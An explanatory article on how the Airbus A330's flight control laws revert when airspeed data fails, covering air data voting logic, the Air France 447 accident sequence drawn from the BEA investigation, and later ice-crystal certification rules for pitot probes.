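# Flight control law reversion and backup airspeed when air data becomes invalid

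## How airliners measure speed and why their flight controls need it

In a fly-by-wire airliner, electrical signals replace most of the cables and rods that once linked the pilot's controls to the wings and tail. The pilot moves a stick, and computers use a rule called a control law to work out how far each control surface should move. The fullest control law also includes protections, which are functions that keep the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Protections need measurements of airspeed and angle of attack, which come from small probes on the outside of the fuselage. Ice, water or an insect nest can make these measurements wrong. Flight control law reversion is the automatic change to a simpler control law when computers, sensors or other equipment can no longer support the full one. One cause is doubtful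 air data, which includes values of speed, altitude, Mach number and angle of attack.

### Speed from two pressures

A pitot probe, a heated tube that faces forward, brings the oncoming air to rest and so senses total pressure (Pt). Static sensors on the fuselage sense the pressure of the surrounding air, or static pressure (Ps). The faster the aircraft flies, the more Pt exceeds Ps. Below the speed of sound, the standard formula ties their ratio to the Mach number M, which is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

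Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

The difference between the two pressures gives calibrated airspeed (CAS), the main speed figure for pilots and computers alike:

CAS = a₀ × √(5 × [((Pt − Ps) / P₀ + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

Here a₀ (661.5 knots) and P₀ (1,013.25 hectopascals) are the speed of sound and the air pressure at sea level in the standard atmosphere.

Calibrated airspeed measures how hard the moving air pushes on the aircraft, which governs both the lift of the wing and the load on the structure. In the thin air at 35,000 feet, it differs greatly from the speed at which the aircraft covers distance. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French investigation into the loss of Air France flight 447, considers an Airbus A330-200 at that height, flying at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. It then supposes that ice in the pitot probe makes the computed Mach number fall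 to 0.3.

| Quantity | Real value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed (actual speed through the air) | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30 knots, headwind | 249 knots, tailwind |

A small pressure error is enough to cause this. By the formula above, total pressure exceeds static pressure by 52% at Mach 0.8 and by 6% at Mach 0.3. When an obstruction builds up inside the tube, the pressure behind it falls towards static pressure, and so does the computed speed. The computed wind becomes absurd because the computer treats the difference between ground speed and true airspeed as wind, and the inertial unit, which senses acceleration and needs no outside air, still gives the correct ground speed of 431 knots. The computed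 altitude also changes slightly, because the fuselage disturbs the air around the static sensors and the computer corrects for that disturbance with a term that depends on Mach number.

Other blockages produce other errors, and Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser describe the main ones in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*. If the pitot tube seals completely and traps its pressure, indicated speed rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends, so the airspeed indicator behaves like an altimeter. A sealed static system has the reverse effect. If the pitot and static systems both seal at once, the reading stays constant, which is perhaps the worst case because a crew expects a steady speed in cruise. They also cite an Airbus count in which pitot obstruction accounted for 44 of 55 reported cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off.

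### The angle-of-attack vane

Lift also depends on the angle at which the air meets the wing, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow over the upper surface breaks up, lift falls, and the wing stalls. Angle of attack is not the same as pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level can have a very large angle of attack.

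An Airbus A330 measures angle of attack with three vanes on the forward fuselage, each of which swings to line up with the passing air. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a Qantas A330 that pitched down without a command from its pilots, describes the mechanism in detail. Each vane sends two independent electrical signals to a computer, which compares them. If they agree, the computer removes a fixed 25-degree offset and adjusts the result for the position of the slats and flaps. The angle is usually 1 to 10 degrees in flight and 2 to 3 degrees in cruise. On the A330, as on most aircraft types, pilots get this information only indirectly, through warnings and markers on the speed scale.

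### Three channels and a standby

The A330 carries three air data inertial reference units. Each contains an air data reference (ADR), which turns probe measurements into speed, Mach number, altitude and angle of attack, and an inertial part, which tracks position, attitude and ground speed. The "Captain" probes feed ADR 1, the "First Officer" probes feed ADR 2, and the "Standby" probes feed ADR 3. The captain's display normally shows data from ADR 1 and the first officer's shows data from ADR 2. Either pilot can switch to ADR 3.

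A fourth source of speed is the standby instrument in the middle of the panel, which takes air pressure straight from the probes, without an ADR in between. Its electronics are separate, but it uses the same pitot probe and static sensors as ADR 3. An A330 cockpit therefore has four computations of airspeed but only three pitot probes. If the standby instrument agrees with ADR 3, that is evidence that the computers work, but not that the pitot probe they share is clear.

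According to BEA, the flight controls, engine management, flight management and guidance, the ground proximity warning, the transponder, and the slats and flaps all depend on ADR data. An ADR can mark its own output as invalid so that other systems ignore it, but only if it can detect the fault internally. When a pitot probe is partly blocked, the ADR can receive an incorrect pressure and calculate a wrong speed from it, even though the ADR itself is working properly. To detect this, a computer has to compare one channel with another.

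### The edges of the flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. At its slow edge is the stall. To hold height, a wing must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, and lift varies roughly with the square of speed multiplied by the angle of attack (counted from α₀, the angle at which lift is zero). An aircraft that slows down must therefore raise its angle of attack. The same relation lets a computer turn a limiting angle into a limiting speed, and Airbus' *Control your speed… in cruise* has the formula behind the marker on the pilots' speed scale:

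Vα PROT = Vc × √((α − α₀) / (αPROT − α₀))

Vc is the current calibrated airspeed, α is the current angle of attack, and αPROT is the angle at which stall protection begins to act. An error in either the measured airspeed or the measured angle of attack therefore shifts the marker.

At high Mach number, shock waves form on the upper surface of the wing and the flow separates at a smaller angle of attack, so the A330's angle-of-attack limits decrease as Mach rises. According to BEA, the stall warning threshold stays level up to about Mach 0.3, declines almost linearly to about Mach 0.75, and then drops faster up to Mach 0.82. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, a margin of some 40 knots. A fixed limit would take effect too late at high altitude or far too early near the ground.

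An angle-of-attack vane alone cannot protect a wing from stalling, because the computer also needs the Mach number to choose the right stall-warning angle. It calculates Mach using pitot probe measurements. When no valid Mach number remains, the A330's warning system uses the threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3, which allows the highest angle of attack before the warning sounds. If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack values as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound, because a vane needs enough airflow to point correctly.

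The upper limits on an airliner's speed are a maximum operating speed, VMO, and a maximum operating Mach number, MMO. Designers leave a margin above both. On Airbus aircraft, test pilots prove the structure to a speed usually about 35 knots above VMO and a Mach number 0.07 above MMO. Whether flying too fast or too slowly is more dangerous depends on altitude. Airbus considers it almost impossible to reach the structural limit at high altitude, where drag rises steeply, and warns instead about gradual loss of speed. At lower altitudes the engines have enough thrust to reach that limit, so overspeed becomes a real threat. Pilots have not always judged the risks this way. BEA attributes a widespread fear of overspeed to flying theory courses that put it on a par with the ordinary stall, and to training that never demonstrates flight well beyond VMO or MMO.

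### Four control laws

The A330 has five flight control computers, three primary (PRIMs) and two secondary (SECs). One PRIM acts as master and calculates the orders, which the others carry out. The control law in force determines what the pilot's stick commands and which protections apply. The table combines BEA's and ATSB's accounts with *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference.

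| Law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick left or right commands | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Pitch attitude, bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load factor and bank angle remain; high speed in reduced form; stall warning instead of stall protection |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load factor remains; bank angle protection goes; high speed protection may go too; stall warning only |
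| Direct | Elevator position | Ailerons and spoilers directly | None; stall warning only |

Load factor is lift divided by weight, so it equals 1 in steady level flight. In normal law, a centred stick commands a load factor of 1, and the computers hold the flight path and trim the tailplane as speed changes. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the angle of attack increases only to its permitted maximum. With too little thrust to stay level, the aircraft descends but does not stall. SKYbrary gives the other limits as 30 degrees of pitch up, 15 degrees down and 67 degrees of bank. Above VMO or MMO, high speed protection adds a nose-up command and reduces how far the pilot can push the nose down. These functions override the stick, which makes them useful but can also make them dangerous when the data is wrong.

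Alternate law is harder for pilots to recognize because the stick still commands load factor, so the aircraft feels much as before in pitch even though its stall protection is gone. In alternate 1, a partial replacement lowers the nose at low speed, but it relies on airspeed rather than angle of attack, so it is of little use when airspeed data has failed. In alternate 2, sideways stick movements directly control the ailerons and spoilers, so the roll response changes as soon as the law changes. In direct law, all the control surfaces the stick commands move in proportion to it, and the pilot must trim by hand.

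Which control law takes over depends on what has failed. According to SKYbrary, certain tailplane faults or the loss of one elevator lead to alternate 1. Faults in two ADRs or two inertial units, or the failure of both engines, lead to alternate 2, and the loss of all three PRIMs leads to direct law. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 also has three modes (normal, secondary and direct), but even its normal mode treats the limits of the flight envelope differently. The control column grows heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed them.

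### Voting, and what defeats it

The PRIMs normally take the median of the three ADR airspeed values, and the control laws use this voted airspeed. If one probe ices up and the channels read 272, 270 and 97 knots, the median is 270 knots, while the average would be 213, a speed that no probe measured. As long as two of the three readings are good, the median equals one of them or lies between them, however wrong the third is.

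If a second probe ices up, the readings might be 272, 97 and 99. The median is now 99, so a computer that discards outliers will reject the correct value, 272, and keep using the two wrong ones. The ATSB reports that designers of the A330's flight controls foresaw this problem for angle of attack but judged a simultaneous failure of two ADRs "extremely improbable".

That judgment is sound if the channels fail independently. If each channel failed once in 10,000 flight hours, to take an invented figure, the chance of two failing in the same hour would be about three in a hundred million. But three probes on one nose fly through the same ice, volcanic ash and rain. Weather that blocks two probes together, even if an aircraft met it only once in a million hours, would make a double failure some thirty times more likely, and more reliable computers would not help. Engineers call such a shared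 cause a common-mode failure. Airbus' *Safety First* (2007), a magazine for its airline customers, warned before the Air France accident that two or even all three ADRs might provide identical but erroneous data, so crews should not instinctively switch off the one that disagrees with the others.

Sensors can also err together because of where they are mounted on the fuselage. Two of the A330's three angle-of-attack vanes sit close together on the right side. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can read wrong in the same direction and outvote the accurate vane on the left. The PRIMs therefore make an exception for angle of attack. Instead of taking the median, they average one vane from each side and use the third for comparison, though this method also proved to have a weakness.

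Majority voting is impossible with only two channels left, so the PRIMs use their average. If the two values differ too much, the PRIMs cannot determine which is wrong, and they reject both and revert to alternate 2.

### When the data are doubtful

At that point a designer can drop the function that depends on the data, so that it cannot act on a false speed. The A330 does this when it reverts to a simpler control law without stall protection. Pilots then have an aircraft that handles differently and has fewer safeguards just when their instruments disagree. The change can also be latched, meaning that it persists after its cause has gone. BEA notes that ice in a pitot probe usually clears within a minute or two, but a PRIM that has rejected an ADR ignores it for the rest of the flight.

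The opposite choice is to keep the function. Systems do this whenever a vote succeeds, rejecting one channel and continuing with the rest without alerting the crew. Crews benefit from this far more often than they know. But if the vote has gone wrong, a protection stays active on false air data and may push the nose down against the efforts of a pilot who can see that nothing is wrong.

The remaining option is to replace the invalid airspeed with an estimate. The oldest method needs no computer, because crews carry tables of the speed that a given pitch attitude and thrust setting produce at a given weight and height. Aircraft makers have since built displays that derive a safe speed range from angle of attack. Janakiraman and colleagues estimate the speed itself with two Kalman filters, which are algorithms that combine a prediction of the aircraft's motion with incoming measurements. One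 filter allows only for ordinary sensor noise. The other also estimates the error in the airspeed reading, and supplies the corrected speed when the evidence favours a fault. They tested the method on data from a simulator of a Citation business jet, not in flight. This kind of estimate also relies on angle-of-attack vane readings, along with accelerations, turn rates and attitude, so a frozen vane could make it wrong even when the pitot probe is clear.

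## Air France 447: how the A330 dropped to alternate law

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330-200 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. At 02:10 UTC on 1 June, it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its measured airspeeds fell sharply, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers changed from normal law to alternate law, which has no stall protection. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea in a stall, killing everyone on board.

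The A330 is designed to drop functions when it can no longer rely on its air data. For almost two years after Air France 447 crashed, investigators had little direct evidence of the failure beyond maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by data link. In BEA's list of them, a message reporting the autopilot off reached the ground at 2 h 10 min 10. The message reporting alternate law followed 13 seconds later, then others reporting autothrust off and faults in other systems that use airspeed, including windshear detection and the limiter on rudder travel. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres and raised both flight recorders in May. BEA's final report combines the recordings with data from the memories of two computers recovered from the seabed to trace the failure almost second by second.

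### How the computers reject an airspeed

The primary flight control computers (PRIMs) calculate a voted airspeed from the three ADRs, normally by taking the median. If they reject one ADR as an outlier, they average the other two. If those two then diverge, the PRIMs reject both and change to alternate 2 law. They also change to alternate 2 law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

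This test checks how fast the voted speed changes, which compensates for the weakness of comparison when two probes ice up together. In the earlier example, the second blocked probe took the voted speed from 270 knots to 99. If that happened within a second, the PRIMs would detect a change that no airliner in cruise can make, since losing even 30 knots in a second takes a deceleration of about 1.6 g. BEA describes the test as a way to detect the blockage of several pitot probes. The test could miss a slower blockage, because a voted speed that fell by 20 knots each second would never exceed the limit. The PRIMs would then depend on comparison again.

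Flight 447 ended up in alternate 2B, a variant that applies when the PRIMs have rejected all three ADRs. The aircraft can then no longer calculate the limiting speeds normally marked on the pilots' speed scale, including the speed at which the stall warning sounds. Some coefficients of the pitch law stop varying with speed and take their values for 330 knots. According to BEA, this hardly changes the aircraft's handling, though it can respond unusually at very low speeds. Roll control is direct, as in any form of alternate 2, without automatic trim, so the pilot has to counter every disturbance by hand.

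Two other computers run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight directors. A flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display that show the recommended pitch and bank. These computers do their own checks on the ADRs and need at least two to pass. They also handle recovery differently from the PRIMs, as the table shows.

| Function | What happens when air data fails | What happens when speeds agree again |
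|---|---|---|
| Stall and speed protections | PRIMs change to alternate 2B | Protections usually stay off for the rest of the flight |
| Autopilot | Disconnects with an alarm | A pilot can re-engage it by pressing a button |
| Autothrust | Disconnects, and thrust locks at its current value | A pilot can re-engage it by pressing a button |
| Flight director bars | Vanish, although the system stays switched on | Bars reappear by themselves after about one second |

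The change of control law is not always permanent. In one of 13 similar events that BEA studied, the aircraft returned to normal law. Flight 447 stayed in alternate 2B until impact.

### From cruise to stall

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2 h 02. The copilot in the right seat, who had 807 hours on the type, was flying. The copilot in the left seat had 4,479. They had talked about climbing out of the cloud layer but judged the air too warm. At about 2 h 08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storm echoes on the radar, selected a slightly lower speed of Mach 0.8, and switched on the engine anti-icing.

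| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 h 10 min 03.5 to 05 | The ADR 2 speed falls, and the ADR 1 speed drops for less than a second. The autopilot disconnects and the PRIMs change to alternate 2B. |
| 2 h 10 min 07 to 10 | The ADR 3 speed drops for three seconds. The autothrust disconnects, thrust locks and the flight director bars vanish. |
| 2 h 10 min 10 to 13 | The stall warning sounds twice, very briefly. |
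| 2 h 10 min 16 | The left-seat copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The copilot flying raises the nose to 11 degrees. |
| 2 h 10 min 36 | The left display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 2 h 10 min 51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
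| About 2 h 11 min 06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| About 2 h 11 min 42 | The captain returns. Within seconds every recorded speed is invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2 h 14 min 28 | The recordings end at the impact. |

The aircraft lost these functions in stages because each computer kept working as long as it accepted two ADRs. The guidance computer behind the engaged autopilot rejected ADRs 1 and 2, which disconnected the autopilot. The other guidance computer kept the autothrust and flight directors working for a few more seconds, until the ADR 3 speed also dropped.

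A gust struck as the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled from level to 8.4 degrees of bank in two seconds. The copilot flying responded with large sideways inputs, at times from stop to stop, and the direct roll response of alternate 2 kept the rolling motion going. At the same time he pulled the nose up. BEA could not establish why, but under one of its hypotheses he may have been trying to regain altitude that the aircraft had not actually lost. A blocked probe can produce a false low Mach number, which also lowers the displayed altitude, by about 300 feet in the earlier example of Mach 0.8 read as 0.3 and 272 knots as 97. On flight 447, the altitude on the right-hand display dropped by about 330 feet, and the vertical speed may have shown a descent of some 600 feet a minute.

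That explains the copilot's first pull on the stick, but not why he kept pulling. The BEA lists several possible reasons, including fixation on the roll, his earlier wish to climb and mental overload, but doesn't choose between them. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate an airliner at that height can reach only by losing speed. Thrust was also too low for level flight, because the autothrust had reduced it seconds before the failure to slow the aircraft to Mach 0.8. The thrust lock then held the fan speed at 84%, when level flight needed about 95%. When the copilot increased thrust at 2 h 10 min 23, the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet a minute.

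The rudder travel limiter also seems to have kept its last value, with no ill effect. According to BEA's *Interim Report n°2* (2009), the limiter recovered from the floating tail fin allowed 7.9 degrees of movement, the setting for Mach 0.8 and 272 knots at 35,000 feet. This suggests that the limiter stopped at the setting for the last valid speed. That setting was safe to hold because the aircraft had been in steady cruise before the failure, whereas the thrust locked in the middle of a correction.

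In alternate law the computers continue to trim the tailplane automatically. As the copilot held the nose up after the stall warning, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The A330's abnormal attitude law stops this automatic trimming. Because the PRIMs had rejected all three ADRs, they could switch to that law only on the basis of inertial measurements such as extreme bank, and the flight never met the conditions for switching.

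### Why the stall warning fell silent

The angle-of-attack vanes did not ice up, but the stall warning also depended on the pitot probes. The computers use the probes' readings to calculate the Mach number that sets the warning's threshold, and they ignore the vanes when measured airspeed is below 60 knots. Both the Mach calculation and the 60-knot limit silenced the warning, at different points in the flight.

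In the first seconds, incorrect Mach values interrupted the stall warning. It sounded for about a second at 2 h 10 min 10 and for less than half a second at 2 h 10 min 13. BEA calculated that it should have continued until 2 h 10 min 15.5 and sounded again from 2 h 10 min 17 to 19. During the gaps, all three Mach values were probably far too low, so the computer applied a threshold of about 10 degrees, suitable for slow flight, and the real angle of attack stayed well below it. BEA worked out the correct threshold by calculating the Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result matched the recorded Mach number well. The crew heard only a fragment of the warning. The left-seat copilot asked "What is that?", and neither pilot mentioned a stall.

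After the stall had developed, the stall warning stopped for a long period because the measured speeds fell below its 60-knot limit. The designers had included this limit to prevent false alarms, because in ordinary service an airliner that slow is on a runway. Flight 447 was falling with its nose up at an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, so the air no longer met the pitot tubes head-on and they measured too low a speed. The aircraft was moving much faster than 60 knots. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a rate of descent equivalent to almost the same speed.

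Because angle-of-attack readings were treated as invalid below 60 knots, the stall warning became misleading. It restarted when a pilot pushed the nose down, which reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speed above 60 knots, and it stopped when he pulled back. After 2 h 11 min 45 the warning restarted ten times, and at least twice the copilot flying seems to have responded by pulling the nose up. No valid angle-of-attack reading after that time was below 35 degrees. BEA considers that it was doubtless already too late to recover the aircraft. But the captain had entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped, and the intermittent sound made it harder for him to work out what was happening.

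### Flight directors that came back

The flight director bars return automatically, so they appeared and disappeared several times in the first minute. They disappeared at 2 h 10 min 08 and returned from 2 h 10 min 17 to 21 in a mode for capturing the cruise altitude. The guidance computers need two consistent speeds to display the bars. The BEA believes all three Mach values were abnormally low for part of that interval, which would mean the bars returned because incorrect speeds agreed.

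The flight director bars returned at 2 h 10 min 26 in a vertical speed mode with a target of a 6,000-foot-a-minute climb. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate because of the pilot's own error, and the mode had apparently taken that rate as its target. For ten seconds the target was this steep climb, although the bars at first showed that he should lower the nose, because he had pitched up more than the target required. When the bars settled at 2 h 10 min 47, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. They stayed on both displays until 2 h 11 min 40, through almost all of the long stall warning.

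BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the copilot who was flying. His pitch attitude stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it, although the stall warning meant he should lower the nose. BEA calculated the bars' position and found that they could have led him towards a nose-up attitude of about 12.5 degrees, which the stall procedure of the time prescribed just after take-off. A pilot who doubted the warning could therefore have taken both the bars and the procedure as confirmation that he should hold the nose high. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can show that he was looking at the bars, but his inputs fit them well.

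Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight directors off, and this crew did not. The autopilot and autothrust had already disconnected automatically. The BEA questions whether the flight director bars should ever return automatically after disappearing, because their return makes them look more trustworthy, as though the computers had checked the data and found it sound.

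### Thirteen flights that ended safely

BEA found 13 earlier cases on the A330 and the four-engined A340 with enough recorded data to study. They involved five airlines and occurred between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, all in cloud and turbulence near strong convection and mostly in air colder than −40 °C.

| What BEA found | Events out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected without action by the crew | 13 |
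| Alternate law lasted to the end of the flight | 12 |
| Autothrust disconnected and thrust locked | 10 |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 |
| Crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event | 7 |
| Crew re-engaged it on two speeds that agreed but were wrong | 2 |
| Crew applied the memory items for unreliable airspeed | 0 |

The lowest speeds recorded on the 13 other aircraft were below 100 knots, and the longest continuous period of invalid speed was 3 minutes 20 seconds. On flight 447, the left display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds. The length of the failure therefore does not explain the accident. All 13 aircraft stayed within the flight envelope and, apart from five deliberate descents, one of them of 3,500 feet, kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

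These crews survived without following the procedure. Its memory items, which pilots should carry out at once without a checklist, include switching off the automation and setting a pitch attitude of 5 degrees. No crew set that attitude or switched off the flight directors, and in five cases the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. Four crews did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable. Most crews held a cruise attitude or descended, which was enough. BEA also compared statements from crews in 17 events, two of which were among the 13, and found the same pattern. Pilots rarely called for the procedure, some could not decide which procedure applied, and many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the rest of what they saw.

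Crews had some reason to doubt the stall warning. In cruise, one degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots of speed, compared with 5 knots at take-off or on approach. The margin to the warning is only about 1.5 degrees, so a gust can trigger it once alternate law has removed the normal protections. Only one of the warnings in the 13 events followed a distinct movement of the controls. Crews therefore learned from experience that the warning meant little, although it sounded for a different reason when a pilot held the nose up.

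A November 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM resembled flight 447 more closely, but BEA left it out of the 13 cases because there was no crew report. After at least two pitot probes iced up at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them to the stop. This first reaction was similar to that of flight 447's crew, but the TAM pilots pushed hard to lower the nose when the stall warning sounded, which it did several times. Over four minutes, the load factor varied between 1.96 and −0.26 g, the nose rose to 13 degrees, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

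The 13 events cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because BEA studied only flights for which it had records and left out other known cases for lack of data. They do show that a crew could survive a sudden loss of airspeed indications in cruise without diagnosing it correctly, and that the A330's safety in this situation did not depend on the procedure meant to ensure it.

### What the crew had to work out

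Certification classed the total loss of airspeed information as a "major" failure, on the assumption that pilots would quickly diagnose it and set a safe pitch and thrust. BEA's human-factors group, which included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, examined whether that assumption was reasonable, and in particular whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way.

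The pilots first noticed the autopilot alarm and took about ten seconds to remark on the airspeed. The left-seat copilot then turned to the ECAM, the screen that lists faults and the required actions on an Airbus. It showed the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change to alternate law, but no message that the speeds disagreed. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The screen has room for only seven lines, and its contents changed quickly as higher-priority messages arrived, so reading it took time and drew attention away from the flight path.

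The aircraft's computers had detected the problem. The PRIMs changed the control law because voted airspeed had fallen suddenly, a sign of several blocked pitot probes. They also generated a fault report on the probes, which reached the ground at 2 h 11 min 49. The pilots saw nothing as explicit. This seems the clearest defect in the design, because one line of text would have been enough to connect the alarms with the right procedure.

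Other cues pushed the crew towards a wrong diagnosis. As the right-hand pitot probe cleared, the speed from ADR 2 jumped back up, and the computer that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead treated the jump as acceleration. For several seconds around the start of the long stall warning, an arrow on the display could therefore show speed rising rapidly. Pilots had also been trained to fear overspeed, and some of that training wrongly linked it to the shaking that an A330 produces only near the stall. The copilot who was flying later said he had the impression of speed, and he pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

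His colleague accidentally prolonged the display problem by switching the right-hand display from ADR 2 to ADR 3. This is a sensible step if ADR 2 has failed, but ADR 2 was about to recover and ADR 3 was still wrong. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for two. BEA cites experiments which found that people under a heavy visual workload tend to miss a rare sound, especially one that contradicts what they see.

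Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and in a scenario without ECAM messages. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Air France had split the manufacturer's unreliable-airspeed procedure into two parts. The memory items applied only if the failure dangerously affected the flight, which pilots generally associated with a risk of hitting the ground. A crew that saw no such risk could go to the other part, which did not begin with a reminder to switch off the automation.

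BEA believes other crews would also be surprised, fail to call for the procedure and disregard the first short stall warnings, and the earlier events support this. The persistent nose-up input is harder to generalise. BEA calls the first pull fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence. None of the 13 crews held the nose up into a sustained stall, so a full explanation must include the particular pilots and their poor coordination as well as the design.

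### Was the reversion sound?

One argument for the reversion is that the protections depend on airspeed and Mach number, both of which were false. The false low Mach numbers raised the stall warning's threshold to an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, which was several degrees too high. A stall protection that used the same Mach numbers to set its limit could have allowed a similar excess. In two of the 13 events, the autothrust did stay on, and the engines' fan speed swung between 48% and 100%.

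BEA also simulated how the aircraft would have behaved if the copilot had not touched the stick. It would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The actual aircraft's vertical motion came mainly from his inputs, and the turbulence eased after about 2 h 10 min 30. So the change to alternate law did not cause the aircraft to leave level flight, and controlling pitch did not require skilful handling.

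That simulation covers only the 54 seconds up to 2 h 10 min 54, because the model is valid only within the tested flight envelope. It therefore provides little evidence of what would have happened if the aircraft had been left alone for several minutes. In alternate law the computers hold the flight path when the stick is centred, even as speed decays. The BEA notes that an aircraft with too little thrust would eventually stall in this way without any movement of the stick, and the thrust lock had fixed the engines at a setting below what level flight required. On an aircraft with conventional controls, the pilot has to pull harder as the speed falls, which warns him through his hands. The A330 lacks this cue because stall protection makes it unnecessary in normal law, but that protection is lost in alternate law.

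The permanent reversion to alternate law is easier to defend than it may seem. Although correct speeds returned to all the displays within about a minute, the aircraft was already stalled or very nearly so by the time the three displays agreed. To return to normal law earlier, the PRIMs would have had to accept speeds as soon as they matched, and matching but false speeds misled two of the other crews into re-engaging an autopilot. The flight director bars did follow such a rule, and they came back at least once on speeds that were probably wrong.

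A stronger objection is that the reversion gave the crew too much to deal with at once. Within a few seconds the pilots lost the autopilot, the autothrust and some of their protections, and the aircraft began to respond differently in roll but not in pitch. They also had to work out that all of this had a single cause. The screen showed that they had lost protections, but not which ones remained, and without a calculated stall speed, the speed scale no longer showed the stall marker. The stall warning, now the last defence, was only audible. The aircraft also lacked the Backup Speed Scale, an optional display that would have shown the crew a safe speed range based on angle of attack.

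On balance, the decision to stop using the airspeed was right but poorly executed. Most of the harm came from parts of the design that the decision did not require, such as the lack of an explanation for the crew, flight director bars that reappeared on their own, and a stall warning that still relied on the failed probes. The designers also discarded more than they had to, because the vanes kept measuring angle of attack correctly through the first minute and the protection lacked only a reliable Mach number. BEA could reconstruct one afterwards from other measurements, though with hindsight and complete recordings, and Airbus later developed systems that make a comparable estimate in flight.

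Before the accident, Airbus, Air France and the regulators had exchanged a good deal of technical information about iced pitot probes, and they responded mainly by improving the probes. Because each affected flight had ended without a serious deviation, they considered the unreliable-airspeed procedure an adequate safeguard and did not examine crews' failure to use it. Air France had started to replace its probes with a newer model, and it modified the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

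## Ice crystal rules for pitot probes and engines

The pitot probes that ice crystals probably blocked on Air France 447 had passed tests stricter than the regulations required. Regulators have since widened the conditions in which probes and engines must keep working. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule in November 2014, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar change in 2015.

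### Why heat does not always keep a probe clear

Most ice on aircraft comes from supercooled water droplets, which stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze on impact. This ice builds up on the outside, where a heater can melt it and a pilot can often see it. Ice crystals are already frozen, and they bounce off cold, dry surfaces. According to the BEA, they leave no visible ice on the nose of a pitot probe, but some enter the opening.

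Air comes to rest in a pitot tube, so no airflow carries ice crystals through it. The heater has to melt them, and the water has to leave through small drain holes. If crystals arrive faster than the probe can melt and drain them, they build up and block the path between the opening and the point where the probe senses pressure. When the aircraft reaches thinner cloud, the heater catches up and the blockage melts.

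All three pitot probes have similar heaters and are exposed to the same ice crystals, so they can become blocked at the same time, even without extraordinary weather. The BEA found that conditions on the night of the accident were normal for the region in June, and that supercooled water was unlikely at 35,000 feet.

### What the probes had been tested for

The regulations then in force required probes to be tested against Appendix C, a set of icing conditions in the certification rules for large aircraft that covers supercooled droplets but not ice crystals. BEA compared the reported losses of airspeed indication in cruise with these conditions and found that most fell outside them.

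Airbus demanded more of its suppliers than the regulations did. It covered Appendix C with ten test points, all with the heater at 106 volts instead of 115, which cuts heating power by about 15%. It multiplied the water concentration by 1.5 to 2, because air flowing round the fuselage concentrates droplets near the probes, then doubled the result as a margin. Sixteen more test points came from a French military specification and one that Airbus developed from 1995 onwards, which added ice crystals, mixtures of crystals and supercooled water, and rain.

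Airbus had to assume a diameter for the ice crystals and chose 1 millimetre. The FAA later settled on 50 to 200 microns, which is 5 to 20 times smaller. According to the BEA, the size of crystals in high cloud was so poorly known that their effect on a probe was hard to evaluate.

Wind tunnels imposed another limit. If a test calls for 190 metres per second and a water concentration of 6.3 grams per cubic metre, but the tunnel can reach only 161 metres per second, engineers raise the concentration so that the probe receives the same mass of water each second:

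6.3 × 190 / 161 = 7.4 grams per cubic metre

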